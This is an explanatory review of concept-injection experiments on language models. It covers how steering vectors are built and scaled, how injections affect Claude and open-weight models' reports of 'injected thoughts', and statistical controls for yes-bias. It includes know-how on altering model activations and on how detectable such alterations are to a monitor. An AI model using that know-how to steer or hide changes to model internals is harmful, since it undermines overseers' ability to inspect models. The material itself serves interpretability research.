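# How Layer, Vector and Token Position Affect the Apparent Source of Content Injected into a Language Model

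## What is injected, where, and what counts as telling its source

Concept injection is an experimental technique for changing what a language model represents without changing the text it receives. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector (a list of numbers) representing a concept, such as "bread", to its internal activations. The prompt may contain nothing about bread. The researcher then asks the model about its own state or lets it continue. The model may report bread as an injected thought, treat it as a word it had intended to say, describe it as part of the prompt or of a picture, or answer without mentioning it.

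The technique comes from activation steering, in which developers add such vectors to change a model's topic, tone or readiness to refuse. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used it to test self-report by asking Anthropic's Claude models whether they detected an injected thought and whether they could still copy the text at the tokens where it was injected. Because the researcher chose the concept, they can check the model's answer, which is rarely possible when a model describes its own workings. But the researcher also chose the layer, how to build the vector and which tokens receive it, and each choice can change where the concept seems to have come from.

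### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google that recurs in this research, has 62 of them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the whole computation as a residual stream. Each token position has one running vector, and every layer reads that vector and adds its own result back in. After layer L, the stream at position t is therefore a plain sum:

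h_t = (starting vector of token t) + (everything that layers 1 to L have added at position t)

Information that enters the stream stays there until some later component writes its negative and so cancels it.

Within a layer, the multi-layer perceptron processes each position separately, while the attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key at every position so far. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the better a position's key matches the query, the more of that position's value the head copies into the current token's stream. In a model that writes from left to right, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the keys and values for earlier tokens never change. The software computes them once and keeps them in the key-value cache.

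An injection continues to affect the model through the cache after the researcher has stopped it. If the vector was present while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, the stored keys and values of that turn carry its effects, and the model reads them when it processes each later token. The experiment in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) relies on this property.

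An injection at layer L and position t therefore changes only the layers above L, at position t and, through attention, at later positions. Earlier positions stay the same, and so do the lower layers, at least until the altered model generates a token, which then enters the bottom layer as ordinary text. If the word "bread" is in the prompt, the lower layers process it before the upper layers do, whereas an injected "bread" concept first appears at layer L, without that earlier processing. For an injection at layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, a relative depth of 0.60, more than half of the layers have processed the prompt before the concept appears. This missing processing is a possible clue to the source, but the architecture alone does not show whether a model uses it.

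A researcher also chooses whether to add the vector to a sentence in the prompt, to the last prompt token only, or to every token of the reply. In models that accept images, the images also enter as tokens (256 of them in Gemma-3-27B). *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) compared injection at those tokens with injection into the answer. Injecting at the image tokens puts the vector where visual content normally appears, whereas injecting at the answer tokens makes it present only while the model generates its report.

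### The injection formula

In its simplest form the intervention is

h ← h + αv

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and position, v is the vector and α is a number that sets the strength. The arrow means that the sum replaces h and the model carries on from there. The relative form first shrinks or stretches v to length 1, written v̂, and then scales it by the length of the activation, written ‖h‖:

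h ← h + α‖h‖v̂

Here α is the relative strength. If an activation has length 100 and α = 0.2, the added vector has length 20. If that vector is perpendicular to the activation, the new length is √(100² + 20²), or about 102, and the activation turns by the angle whose tangent is 0.2, about 11 degrees. If the two vectors point the same way, the length grows to 120 and the direction does not change. The perpendicular case is a good approximation for a random direction, because two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. A concept vector may point partly along the activation or partly against it.

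The change in direction usually matters more than the change in length, because a layer's components rescale the stream to a standard size before processing it. Assuming again that the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, a relative strength of 0.4 turns the activation by 22 degrees. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues settled on 0.2 for Gemma-3-27B but 1.3 for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. A strength of 1.3 turns the activation by 52 degrees, and the added vector is then longer than the original activation.

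### Four ways to build the vector

The commonest recipe subtracts neutral prompts from a prompt about the concept. Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread", recorded the activation at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for the same request about other words:

v = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about w") over the other words w

The subtraction removes what all these requests share, such as their wording and the chat format. For properties that no single word captures, Lindsey used contrasting pairs, such as a prompt in capital letters and a control prompt. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues averaged over 50 baseline words. They also made visual vectors by averaging the activations on one picture's image tokens and subtracting the average over pictures of all their concepts.

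A vector from this recipe may hold more than the concept. Lindsey recorded it when the model was about to talk about bread, and pointed out that the model could therefore plausibly mistake an injection for a plan to say the word. The baseline does not cancel that part, because in the baseline prompts the model is about to talk about something else. The vector also comes from the model's response to text, so it could equally suggest that the word was in the text. The recipe may therefore bias the apparent source, apart from any effect of the layer chosen.

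A second construction takes the first principal component of contrastive pairs. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues paired the request "Please talk about cats." with "Please talk about anything.", added varied openings of the reply, and centred the resulting activations. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred activations x vary most, given by the vector u of length 1 that maximises the sum of (u · x)². It follows the concept only if the concept is the main thing that varies. The researcher has to choose the final vector's sign, because u and −u fit equally well, and its length, because u always has length 1. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked that steering the model with the "cat" vector made it talk about cats.

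These two methods can give different directions. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) built vectors by ten alternative methods and measured the cosine similarity between each and the mean-difference vector, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. A logistic-regression classifier trained to separate the two sets of activations gave a direction with a cosine of 0.856, an angle of about 31 degrees. The first principal component had a cosine of only 0.287, or about 73 degrees, so two vectors labelled "bread" can be closer to perpendicular than to parallel.

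A sparse-autoencoder feature needs no prompts about the concept. The autoencoder is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant vector, the d's are the dictionary entries, called decoder directions, and the f's are the amounts of each in a given activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once, so most of the f's are zero for any given token. Researchers then name each entry based on the texts on which it is active, using a label such as "bread" or "baked goods". To inject the feature, they add a multiple of its decoder direction. The name is an interpretation made after training, whereas in the prompt-based recipes the researcher picks the word first.

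The control is a random vector. The researcher draws each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of a concept vector. If the model reports an injection as often for the random vector as for the concept vector, its reports show only that it is sensitive to disturbance. Two vectors of the same length may still affect the model differently, because later layers may respond strongly to a direction the model uses and hardly at all to one it doesn't.

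### Why strengths do not compare across papers

In the simple formula, α multiplies a vector whose length depends on the layer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that raw concept vectors in Gemma-3-27B grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41. If the raw vector has length 10 at layer 21 and 200 at layer 41, a strength of 2 adds a vector of length 20 at the lower layer and 400 at the higher one. An experiment that moves the injection to a higher layer while holding α fixed therefore changes the injection's size as well as its depth. How much this matters depends on how much the activations also grow between those layers, which the relative form corrects for. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also uses the relative form, with a vector of length 1 and a strength proportional to each token's activation.

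The published settings use widely different scales. One setting comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how open-weight models detect injections.

| Study | Model | Layers | What α multiplies | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | one, about two-thirds of the way up | concept vector from the same layer | 2 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma-3-27B | 37 of 62 | concept vector by Lindsey's recipe | 4 |
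| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 37 of 62 | direction of length 1, times activation length | 0.2 |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | seven open-weight models | one, about two-thirds of the way up | mean difference at its raw length | 0.5 to 16 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 21 to 42 of 64 | first principal component | 20 |

Two of these studies inject at the same layer of the same model, one with a strength of 4 and the other with 0.2. If the 4 multiplies the raw vector, the two injections are the same size only when that vector is one-twentieth as long as the activation. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inject across the whole middle third of the model, so a strength of 20 means a series of additions rather than one. The number of tokens also matters. Fonseca Rivera and Africa normally alter only the last token of the prompt, while Lindsey adds the vector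 throughout the reply. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues point out that even identical relative strengths equalise only the size of the added vector, not its effect on behaviour.

In Lindsey's layer comparisons, each vector comes from the same layer where it is injected, so changing the injection layer also changes the vector. Injection at a layer may work well because the model represents the concept clearly there, or because later layers process the added vector in a useful way. A single curve of success against depth cannot separate these two explanations.

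### Detection, identification and reported source

Adding αv to h produces a single vector that doesn't mark which part was injected. To report the source correctly, the model has to use other evidence. The sum may have an unusual length or direction. The concept may clash with the prompt, or it may be absent from the lower layers and earlier positions where content from the context would have left traces.

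People face a related problem in telling what they perceived from what they imagined, which the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described in 1981 as reality monitoring. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) summarises an account in which human memories carry no label of origin either, and people infer the source from cues. Memories of perceived events tend to hold more sensory detail, and memories of imagined ones more trace of the mental work that produced them. These cues can mislead people, who in general mistake imagined things for perceived ones more often than the reverse. For example, people who imagine words in another speaker's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard that speaker say them. The strength of the signal is another such cue. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023)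 asked some 270 people to imagine a striped pattern while they watched visual noise, then faded in a real pattern without warning. When the real pattern matched the imagined one, 41 percent judged it real, compared with 25 percent when it did not. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the two signals mix, and that people call the mixture real once its strength crosses a threshold. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) argued that no single cue, whether sensory richness or deliberate control, separates imagination from perception in every case. The comparison with language models is useful but loose, because an injected vector comes neither from the input nor from the model's own computation, and the human experiments have no counterpart for this third category.

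Detection means that the model reports an injection. A detection rate is uninformative without the false-positive rate, which is the share of trials without an injection in which the model still reports one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base version of Gemma-3-27B, before any training as an assistant, reported injections in about 40 percent of trials with an injection and 42 percent of trials without one, so it was not detecting injections.

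Identification means that the model names the right concept. It can succeed without detection, because a "bread" vector in a late layer makes the model more likely to say "bread" whatever the question was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* isolates this ability by prefilling the start of the model's reply with a statement that it detects an injected thought, then letting the model supply the topic. The study scores this forced identification separately from the rate at which the model both detects and names the concept without the prefill.

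The reported source is where the model says the content came from. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measure it by having the model fill in separate fields for what it sees, whether a thought was injected, and what the thought is. If the injected concept appears in the field for visible objects, the model has identified the right concept but attributed it to something it sees. Their strictest score therefore requires the model to report an injection, name the right concept as the thought, and not list that concept as something seen. Lindsey tests another possible source, the model's own intention, by forcing an unlikely word into the reply and asking whether the model meant to say it. The tests offer different options, and a model that can answer only "intended" or "accident" cannot report an injection.

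### Two meanings of "indistinguishable"

Injected and context-derived content can be indistinguishable in the sense that the model reports no difference between them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found something close to this in four open-weight models, which often reported an injection when only the wording of the prompt had pushed them towards a concept. Correct reports can also be ambiguous. If an experiment contains only normal and injected trials, "my state is unusual" and "my activations were altered" are true on exactly the same trials, so accuracy cannot show whether the model is detecting an alteration or just an unusual state. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation passes a threshold, which could detect injections reliably without monitoring the state as such.

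"Indistinguishable" can also mean that no measurement of the activations would find a difference. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves, under mild assumptions about the network, that injected content is almost never indistinguishable in this sense. There are only countably many possible prompts, so there are only countably many differences between the activations they produce. A random vector drawn from a continuous distribution and added at a single position has probability zero of equalling any of those differences, and so of moving one prompt's activation exactly onto another's. Vectors that researchers extract from the model are not random, but the paper extends the result to vectors computed as mean differences. It also shows that when a vector is designed to force a match at one position, the activations of the two sequences almost surely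 differ again at the next token.

The theorem concerns exact equality, and that limits its practical meaning. An addition a million times smaller than the activation also leaves the set of states that prompts can produce, yet it might change nothing that the model does. Whether anyone could find the trace depends on its size relative to the ordinary variation between prompts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa give a formula for this, in which Σ is the covariance matrix that describes how activations vary naturally:

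signal-to-noise ratio = α √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

Two added vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how visible they are to an outside observer. A vector of length 20 gives a ratio of 2 along a direction in which natural activations have a standard deviation of 10, but a ratio of 10 along one with a standard deviation of 2, where it is far easier to spot. The formula assumes that natural activations follow a bell curve with the same spread for every prompt, and that the observer already knows v. Detection is harder when a monitor must search for an unknown vector.

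## Claude asked to report injected thoughts and to copy the text beneath them

An injection almost always leaves some trace in a model's activations, but the model may be unable to use it. In work first published in October 2025, Lindsey tested whether Claude models can use this trace. In one experiment, the model only has to report the injected thought. In the other, Lindsey injects the concept at the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asks the model to name the word it is thinking about in one run and to copy the sentence exactly in another.

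### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey credits a model with introspective awareness if its description of some aspect of its internal state meets four criteria. The description must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that a different state would have caused a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The third criterion is internality, which requires the state to influence the description inside the network, without passing through text the model has already written. A model steered hard towards bread might write a few sentences about bread, read them back and conclude that it is thinking about bread, as any other reader could. The last criterion is metacognitive representation, which requires the model to register that it has a certain thought before or while it reports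 the thought.

To explain this last criterion, Lindsey imagines someone pushing a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about. The model begins its answer with "I am thinking about", and the push makes the next word "love". The sentence is true and the model's state caused it, but the model did not need to represent anything about its own thoughts before it produced the final word.

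Asking whether the model detects an injected thought makes this shortcut harder. A vector for bread raises the probability of the word "bread", but there is no obvious reason for it to raise the probability of "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* relays the same argument, that the vector has no direct connection to the concept of receiving an injection. Lindsey still treats a correct "yes" as indirect evidence, and did not locate a metacognitive representation in any of the models.

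### Injection from "Trial 1" onwards

In the prompt, the user introduces themselves as an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's neural activity and will do so on half of the trials. The model's first reply is a scripted "Ok." The researcher then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey added the vector to every token from the blank line before "Trial 1" through the end of the reply. The model processed the earlier explanation of the experiment without the vector. Later tokens can attend to both parts, so a model could use the contrast between them as a clue, but Lindsey did not vary the starting point under this prompt, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether Claude uses it.

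Most of the 50 concepts are tangible things, such as dust, trumpets, aquariums and bread, but a few, such as secrecy and peace, are less tangible. Lindsey built the concept vectors with the "Tell me about bread" recipe, using 100 baseline words. He tested strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at roughly evenly spaced layers, with 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. To succeed, a reply had to answer yes, name the right concept, report the thought before mentioning the concept, and be coherent. The order matters for the internality criterion, because a model that reports the thought first cannot have worked it out from seeing the word in its own text. Under the grading instructions, a reply such as "Yes, I detect a bread" fails because it suggests that the model is sensing an object rather than having a thought. A reply that invents context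 missing from the question also fails, under the coherence instructions that Lindsey prints in full in the original version. A model that took the injected concept for part of its surroundings would therefore fail even if it named the concept correctly. The grader may, however, accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word, which doesn't mention an injection.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. Without an injection, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic released to users) reported a thought in 100 trials.

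The 20 percent success rate comes from 10 successes in 50 trials, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 11 to 33 percent. It is also the highest rate among many combinations of layer and strength, and picking the highest tends to overstate the true rate. The absence of false positives in 100 trials is more certain, since a model with a true false-positive rate of 3 percent would have only about a 5 percent chance of producing none.

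It also shows that these models readily answer no. The prompt leads them to expect an injection on half the trials, so a model that guessed would raise many false alarms. Some of the 80 percent failure rate may therefore come from reluctance to answer yes rather than a failure to register the vector.

### How the failures change with layer and strength

At strength 2, Opus 4.1's success rate peaks at a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model. The other Claude models usually peak in the upper half, some less sharply. Strengths 2 and 4 work about equally well overall, though the best strength varies by concept.

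Away from these settings, the replies go wrong in several ways, and they also place the concept differently. These examples come from Lindsey's transcripts:

| Injection | Concept | Reply | Where the reply places the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| best layer, strength 2 | constellations | reports an injected thought and names it | an injection |
| best layer, strength 2 | secrecy | names concealment, but is unsure whether it came from an injection or from its own reflection on the task | undecided |
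| not stated | ocean | denies any injected thought, then adds that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed" | no source given |
| late layer | amphitheaters | denies an injection, says "amphitheaters" in mid-sentence, then reports one | its own words first, then an injection |
| high strength | dust | describes "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust" | something it senses |
| high strength | vegetables | "fruits and vegetables are good for me" | a fact about itself |

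When the injection is weak, Claude usually just denies noticing an injected thought. Lindsey notes that the concept may be below a threshold in these cases, but Claude fails to report some concepts even at strengths where it reports others.

The late-layer failures fit the structure of a transformer. When the vector enters near the top, few layers remain in which the model could compute that something is out of place, but the vector can still directly raise the score of the next word. The model then outputs "amphitheaters", which enters the bottom layer as ordinary text on the following step. The injected concept is now context-derived content, and the model can detect from the text that it is out of place, as any reader could. Such a reply is accurate and even grounded, but it fails the internality criterion because it relies on the model's own output.

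In this experiment, injected content is most clearly mistaken for something else when the injection is too strong. The model stops treating dust as a topic in its thoughts and describes dust as present. Similarly, people judge a mixture of imagined and real signals to be real once it is strong enough. The resemblance may be limited, though, because at high strengths Claude also loses track of the question and eventually produces garbled text. The sensory description may therefore be one symptom of a general breakdown rather than a judgement about source.

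How well a concept fits the prompt may also affect its apparent source. Secrecy suits a prompt about hidden interventions, and in the reply about secrecy the model suggests that the thought may have come from the task. In the reply about constellations, it says that nothing in the context gives it a reason to think of stars. If Claude relies on a mismatch between concept and context, it should more easily mistake an injected concept for its own when the concept suits the prompt. Two transcripts cannot establish this, and Lindsey warns that Claude may have made up every part of such replies except the detection and the name of the concept, which are the only parts the experiment can check.

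### Vectors without a meaning

Lindsey found that whether Claude reports an injection depends on the vector's direction as well as its size. Opus 4.1 reported an injection for random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, which is four times the length that works for concepts. Even then, it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. The rate for concept vectors was 20 percent, but those trials counted only if the model also named the concept. Random vectors have no correct name, so their 9 trials count detection alone, and comparing the two rates understates the difference.

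Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their sign reversed. The reversed bread vector points away from bread and towards the average of the baseline words, so it has no clear meaning. At strength 4, reversed vectors worked about as well as the originals. For both reversed and random vectors, the words the model claimed to notice followed no visible pattern and included "mirror", "water", "home" and "Pennsylvania". Lindsey suspects that the model made up these answers but thinks it may really have detected the injections.

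Detection therefore doesn't require a concept that the model can name. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the injected-thought test and also argues that detecting an injection is separate from identifying its content. The direction still matters, because Claude reports additions along random directions less often than additions of a concept vector or its reverse. A concept vector for bread and its reverse lie along the same line, and the model's own activations vary along that line whenever people mention bread. Most random directions probably carry less of this natural variation, which should make additions along them easier for an outside observer to spot. The injections that stand out most statistically may therefore be among those the model is least likely to report.

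The type of concept also affected the success rate. Lindsey compared famous people, countries, concrete nouns, verbs and abstract nouns, using 50 words for each. Opus 4.1 had some success in every category and did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Lindsey takes such differences as a hint that the model may detect unusual activity only along certain directions. Vector length could also contribute, if the vectors for abstract nouns are longer than the others.

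### What the question and the training contribute

A concept vector might make Claude more inclined to say yes to anything. To check, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs or whether the model gets tired. Opus 4.1 said yes no more often than before. (Open-weight models do not all pass such a test.)

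The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought may be the easiest way to bring bread up. Lindsey therefore added a line to the prompt telling the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detects nothing. Opus 4.1 could then mention bread after either answer, and it still detected the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials.

Claude is much less likely to connect the disturbance with a particular concept when the prompt doesn't explain the experiment or use the word "injected". When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the same injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the concept. In one of these, the injected concept was "amphitheaters" and the model wrote of grand concert halls within its processing. Lindsey also asked "What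 are you thinking about?" with the vector applied to every token. Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 named the concept much more often than the other models, but as in the "love" example, a model can answer this question correctly just by saying the word that the injection makes more likely.

The experiment covered nine production models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 had the highest success rates, but success among the others did not closely follow their general ability. Lindsey also tested base models and "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trained to avoid refusals. The base models had fairly high false-positive rates, and none had a success rate above its false-positive rate. Some helpful-only versions also had many false positives, but others, including those of Opus 3 and Haiku 3.5, had success rates well above their false-positive rates. Later training thus changes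 how willing a model is to report an injection, and may also change its ability to detect one. The models differ in too many ways for this comparison to separate the two effects.

### A sentence underneath the vector

The vectors come from Claude's responses to text, so when Claude reports an injected thought, it might be relying on something like a hallucinated prompt. Lindsey tested this by injecting the vector at the tokens of a sentence that the model also had to read, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly."

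One version of the prompt asks the model which word it thinks about when it reads the sentence, and the other asks it to repeat the sentence. Both add "Answer immediately." The vector is injected only on the sentence's tokens, so the concept can reach the reply only through attention to those positions. In the injected-thought experiment, the vector also acts directly on each token of the reply.

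Lindsey used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a concept, with injection strengths from 1 to 16. To score Claude's report of the thought, a grading model picked the word most closely related to Claude's answer from a list of ten that included the injected concept. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time. A copy counted as correct only if the reply contained the whole sentence word for word. A pair counted as a success only if Claude passed both tests, so guessing would succeed on at most 10 percent of pairs.

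All the models did well above chance at their best settings, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded only at an intermediate injection strength and within a limited range of layers. It did best about two-thirds of the way up the model, at the same layer as in the injected-thought experiment.

The vector thus did not overwrite the text. At this depth, the layers below the injection still process the clock sentence as usual. Attention heads in those layers can carry its words forward to the reply, while heads higher up pick up the added concept. Lindsey suggests this division between early and later layers as one explanation. The alternative is that text and thought occupy different sets of directions within the same layers, and the two instructions engage different heads to read them. Lindsey did not find the result especially surprising, since earlier interpretability work had already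 shown that the middle and late layers hold more abstract content than the words themselves. The new finding is that the wording of the question determines which content the model retrieves.

This falls short of knowing where the concept came from. Any association with the line can answer the question about thoughts, so "bread" is acceptable whether it came from a researcher, the sentence or chance. Claude is never asked whether the thought is foreign, and because the questions come in separate runs, it never has to separate the injected thought from the text in a single reply. The exact copy shows that Claude did not insert "bread" into the sentence, but not whether Claude would say the line had been about bread if asked.

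The result also depends on the prompt's wording. Lindsey observed informally that the Opus models do substantially worse without "Answer immediately", and so presents the finding as proof that the ability exists and makes no claim about how general it is. Each experiment uses only one or a few prompt templates, and ordinary training and use do not involve injected vectors.

Lindsey suggests that the two experiments may draw on common mechanisms because both effects peak at two-thirds of depth. But both experiments also use the same vectors, so the peak could mark the layer where this method of making vectors captures concepts best. Another result counts against that explanation. When Lindsey injected the same vectors ahead of a word forced into the model's reply, the effect peaked slightly above the middle of the network, and injecting at two-thirds of depth had no effect. The best layer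 therefore depends on the task as well as on how well the vector represents the concept.

### Naming an injected concept in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after these experiments. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) gave it a variant of the injected-thought prompt. They prefilled the model's claim to have detected a thought, so their experiment measures how well it identifies injected thoughts but not how often it detects them.

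With no injection, Sonnet 4.5 most often completes the prefilled claim of detection with "elephant". The researchers found a representation of "elephant" already present as the model read the user's question, at the comma after "If so". They inferred that the model partly looks back at the question's tokens for its answer, and tested this by injecting a concept across the user's turn but not the reply. Sonnet 4.5 then named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected "lightning", the model said the word at the point where it had to name the thought, and not earlier in the reply. The model's own "elephant" and the injected "lightning" thus seem to reach the answer by the same route, and the model names either one as the injected thought once the claim of detection is in place.

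These injections used a different kind of vector. For each layer L, Gurnee and colleagues estimated how a small change in the residual stream shifts the final layer, at the same position or later ones, averaged over a thousand texts:

J_L = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_L(t), over positions t and t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this matrix by the one that turns final activations into word scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say that token now or later. The researchers call these directions Jacobian-lens vectors. In Sonnet 4.5, they yield readable concepts from a little over a third of the way up the layers, but in the last few layers they mostly give the word the model is about to write. This change is consistent with the late-layer failures of Opus 4.1, where the model voiced an injected concept before registering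 it as a thought.

They then split concept vectors made by Lindsey's recipe into two parts. The first was the vector's best approximation as a sum of 16 Jacobian-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the second was the remainder. The Jacobian-lens part held a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance, which corresponds to about a quarter of its length. When scaled up to the same size as the other injections, this part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as pure Jacobian-lens vectors did. The remainder seldom did so, even at several times the strength, and its effect fell almost to zero when the researchers also prevented later layers from rebuilding the Jacobian-lens part from it.

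Most of a "Tell me about bread" vector therefore does little to help the model name bread, at least in Sonnet 4.5. Two vectors with the same label and length could differ widely in how easily a model names their concept, depending on how much each vector's construction method captures of the small component that helps with naming.

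## At which layers a "yes" means more than disturbance

Injecting a vector disturbs everything the model computes afterwards, including its choice between "yes" and "no". A model may start answering "yes" because the disturbance has weakened its usual "no", without detecting the injection. Lindsey checked Opus 4.1 for this bias by asking unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", but the check works only if the disturbance can flip those answers as easily as the answer to the question about injection.

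### How a confident "no" hides the effect

A model gives each possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If we consider only the two answers, the probability of yes depends on the gap d = logit(yes) − logit(no):

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a model leans towards "no" on the injection question, with a gap of −3, and is certain that the Earth is not flat, with a gap of −12. The table shows two ways an injection might change both gaps.

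| Question | No injection | Fixed push of +4 | Gap shrinks by 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected thought? | −3 (5% yes) | +1 (73% yes) | −1.8 (14% yes) |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 (0.0006% yes) | −8 (0.03% yes) | −7.2 (0.07% yes) |

With the fixed push, the answer to the injection question would flip and the answer to the factual one would not, although both gaps moved by the same amount. Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, found this pattern in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. A vector for capital letters raised the gap for "Do you detect an injected thought?" and for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" in much the same way across layers and strengths. At intermediate strengths, only the answer to the first question flipped.

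Small changes in the probability of yes on control questions are therefore weak evidence that injection doesn't bias the model toward yes in general. In the experiments of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, injection raised that probability by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about injection, and by less than 0.2 points on questions with an obvious answer. The larger change is about 4.4 logits, which would raise the probability by only 0.14 points if the gap between yes and no started at −11 logits. Injection could therefore have shifted the logits equally on both kinds of question. Questions that the model often gets wrong were a better test. On those, the probability of yes changed by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than it did on the injection question.

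Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, measured the gap itself in 14 open-weight models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven relative depths and five strengths. For each model, Sridharan subtracted the shift on factual questions from the shift on the injection question. The difference averaged 0.01 logits but ranged from +4.14 in Qwen-1.7B to −2.83 in Qwen-32B. The best predictor of a question's shift was its gap before the injection. The more confident the "no" was, the further the answer moved towards "yes". Sridharan concluded that injection pulls gaps towards zero, as in the last column of the table.

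To test this, Sridharan also asked questions whose answer is yes, such as "Is the Earth round?" A general push towards yes would strengthen that answer, while a pull towards zero would weaken it. The answer weakened in several models, including Gemma-27B, but strengthened in others. The pull towards zero became clear only when Sridharan plotted all the questions by their initial gap.

If injection does shrink gaps, subtracting the factual shift can hide real detection. Qwen-32B started at −2.4 on the injection question and −8.9 on the factual ones. Shrinking both by the same fraction moves the factual gap further, and the resulting negative score could hide a small additional effect on the injection question. Shrinking a gap towards zero also cannot make a model that favoured "no" favour "yes", so it cannot by itself explain a model that says yes more than half the time.

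The two shifts became harder to separate at higher layers. In Qwen-8B, the correlation between them was 0.40 for injections 14 percent of the way up the model and 0.996 for injections near the top. In this model, a "yes" therefore gives almost no specific information about an injection at a late layer, though it might about one at an early layer.

### Two large open models, layer by layer

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on a larger scale, testing Qwen3-235B-A22B and Llama-3.1-405B with 821 concepts and layers from 20 to 90. Neither model reported an injection on trials without one. On trials with one, Qwen detected an injection 30 to 60 percent of the time at the more favourable settings.

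They then injected the ten best-detected concepts while asking 20 unrelated questions, at 15 layers and five strengths. Qwen normally answered no to 18 of these questions. Under injection, it said yes 22.7 percent of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, but less than 3 percent of the time to each of the other 17. Llama's only marked exception was the question of whether snakes have eyelids, to which it said yes 11.2 percent of the time.

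These answers could still hide a push towards yes that was too weak to overturn a confident "no", but Lederman and Mahowald also tracked the odds of yes against no through the network. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. On the unrelated questions, injection mostly left the odds of yes at or below their usual level. On the injection question, it multiplied the odds by a million to a trillion (a shift of 14 to 28 logits), even in trials where the model went on to deny an injection. The lens is only a rough guide in lower layers, which may not encode answers as the last layer does. Even so, neither a uniform push towards yes nor a uniform pull towards zero would raise the odds on one kind of question and leave them level or lower on the other.

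In a control that resembles the injection question more closely, Lederman and Mahowald kept the prompt's reference to 50 percent of trials but asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen always said no without an injection. With one, it sometimes said yes, and the rate peaked at 12 to 16 percent of trials at layer 30 and fell at later layers. Some of the "yes" answers in the main experiment may therefore occur because injection makes Qwen more likely to accept strange claims in this format.

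In another control, they injected the vector into the model while it processed a transcript about a different model, then asked whether that other model had received an injection. The transcript contains no evidence either way. For injections at many layers, Qwen and Llama answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves, and at some strengths more often, so a "yes" at those layers is poor evidence that the model has noticed something about its own state. Qwen answered yes more often about itself than about the other model most clearly at layers 20 to 35, about a fifth to two-fifths of the way up.

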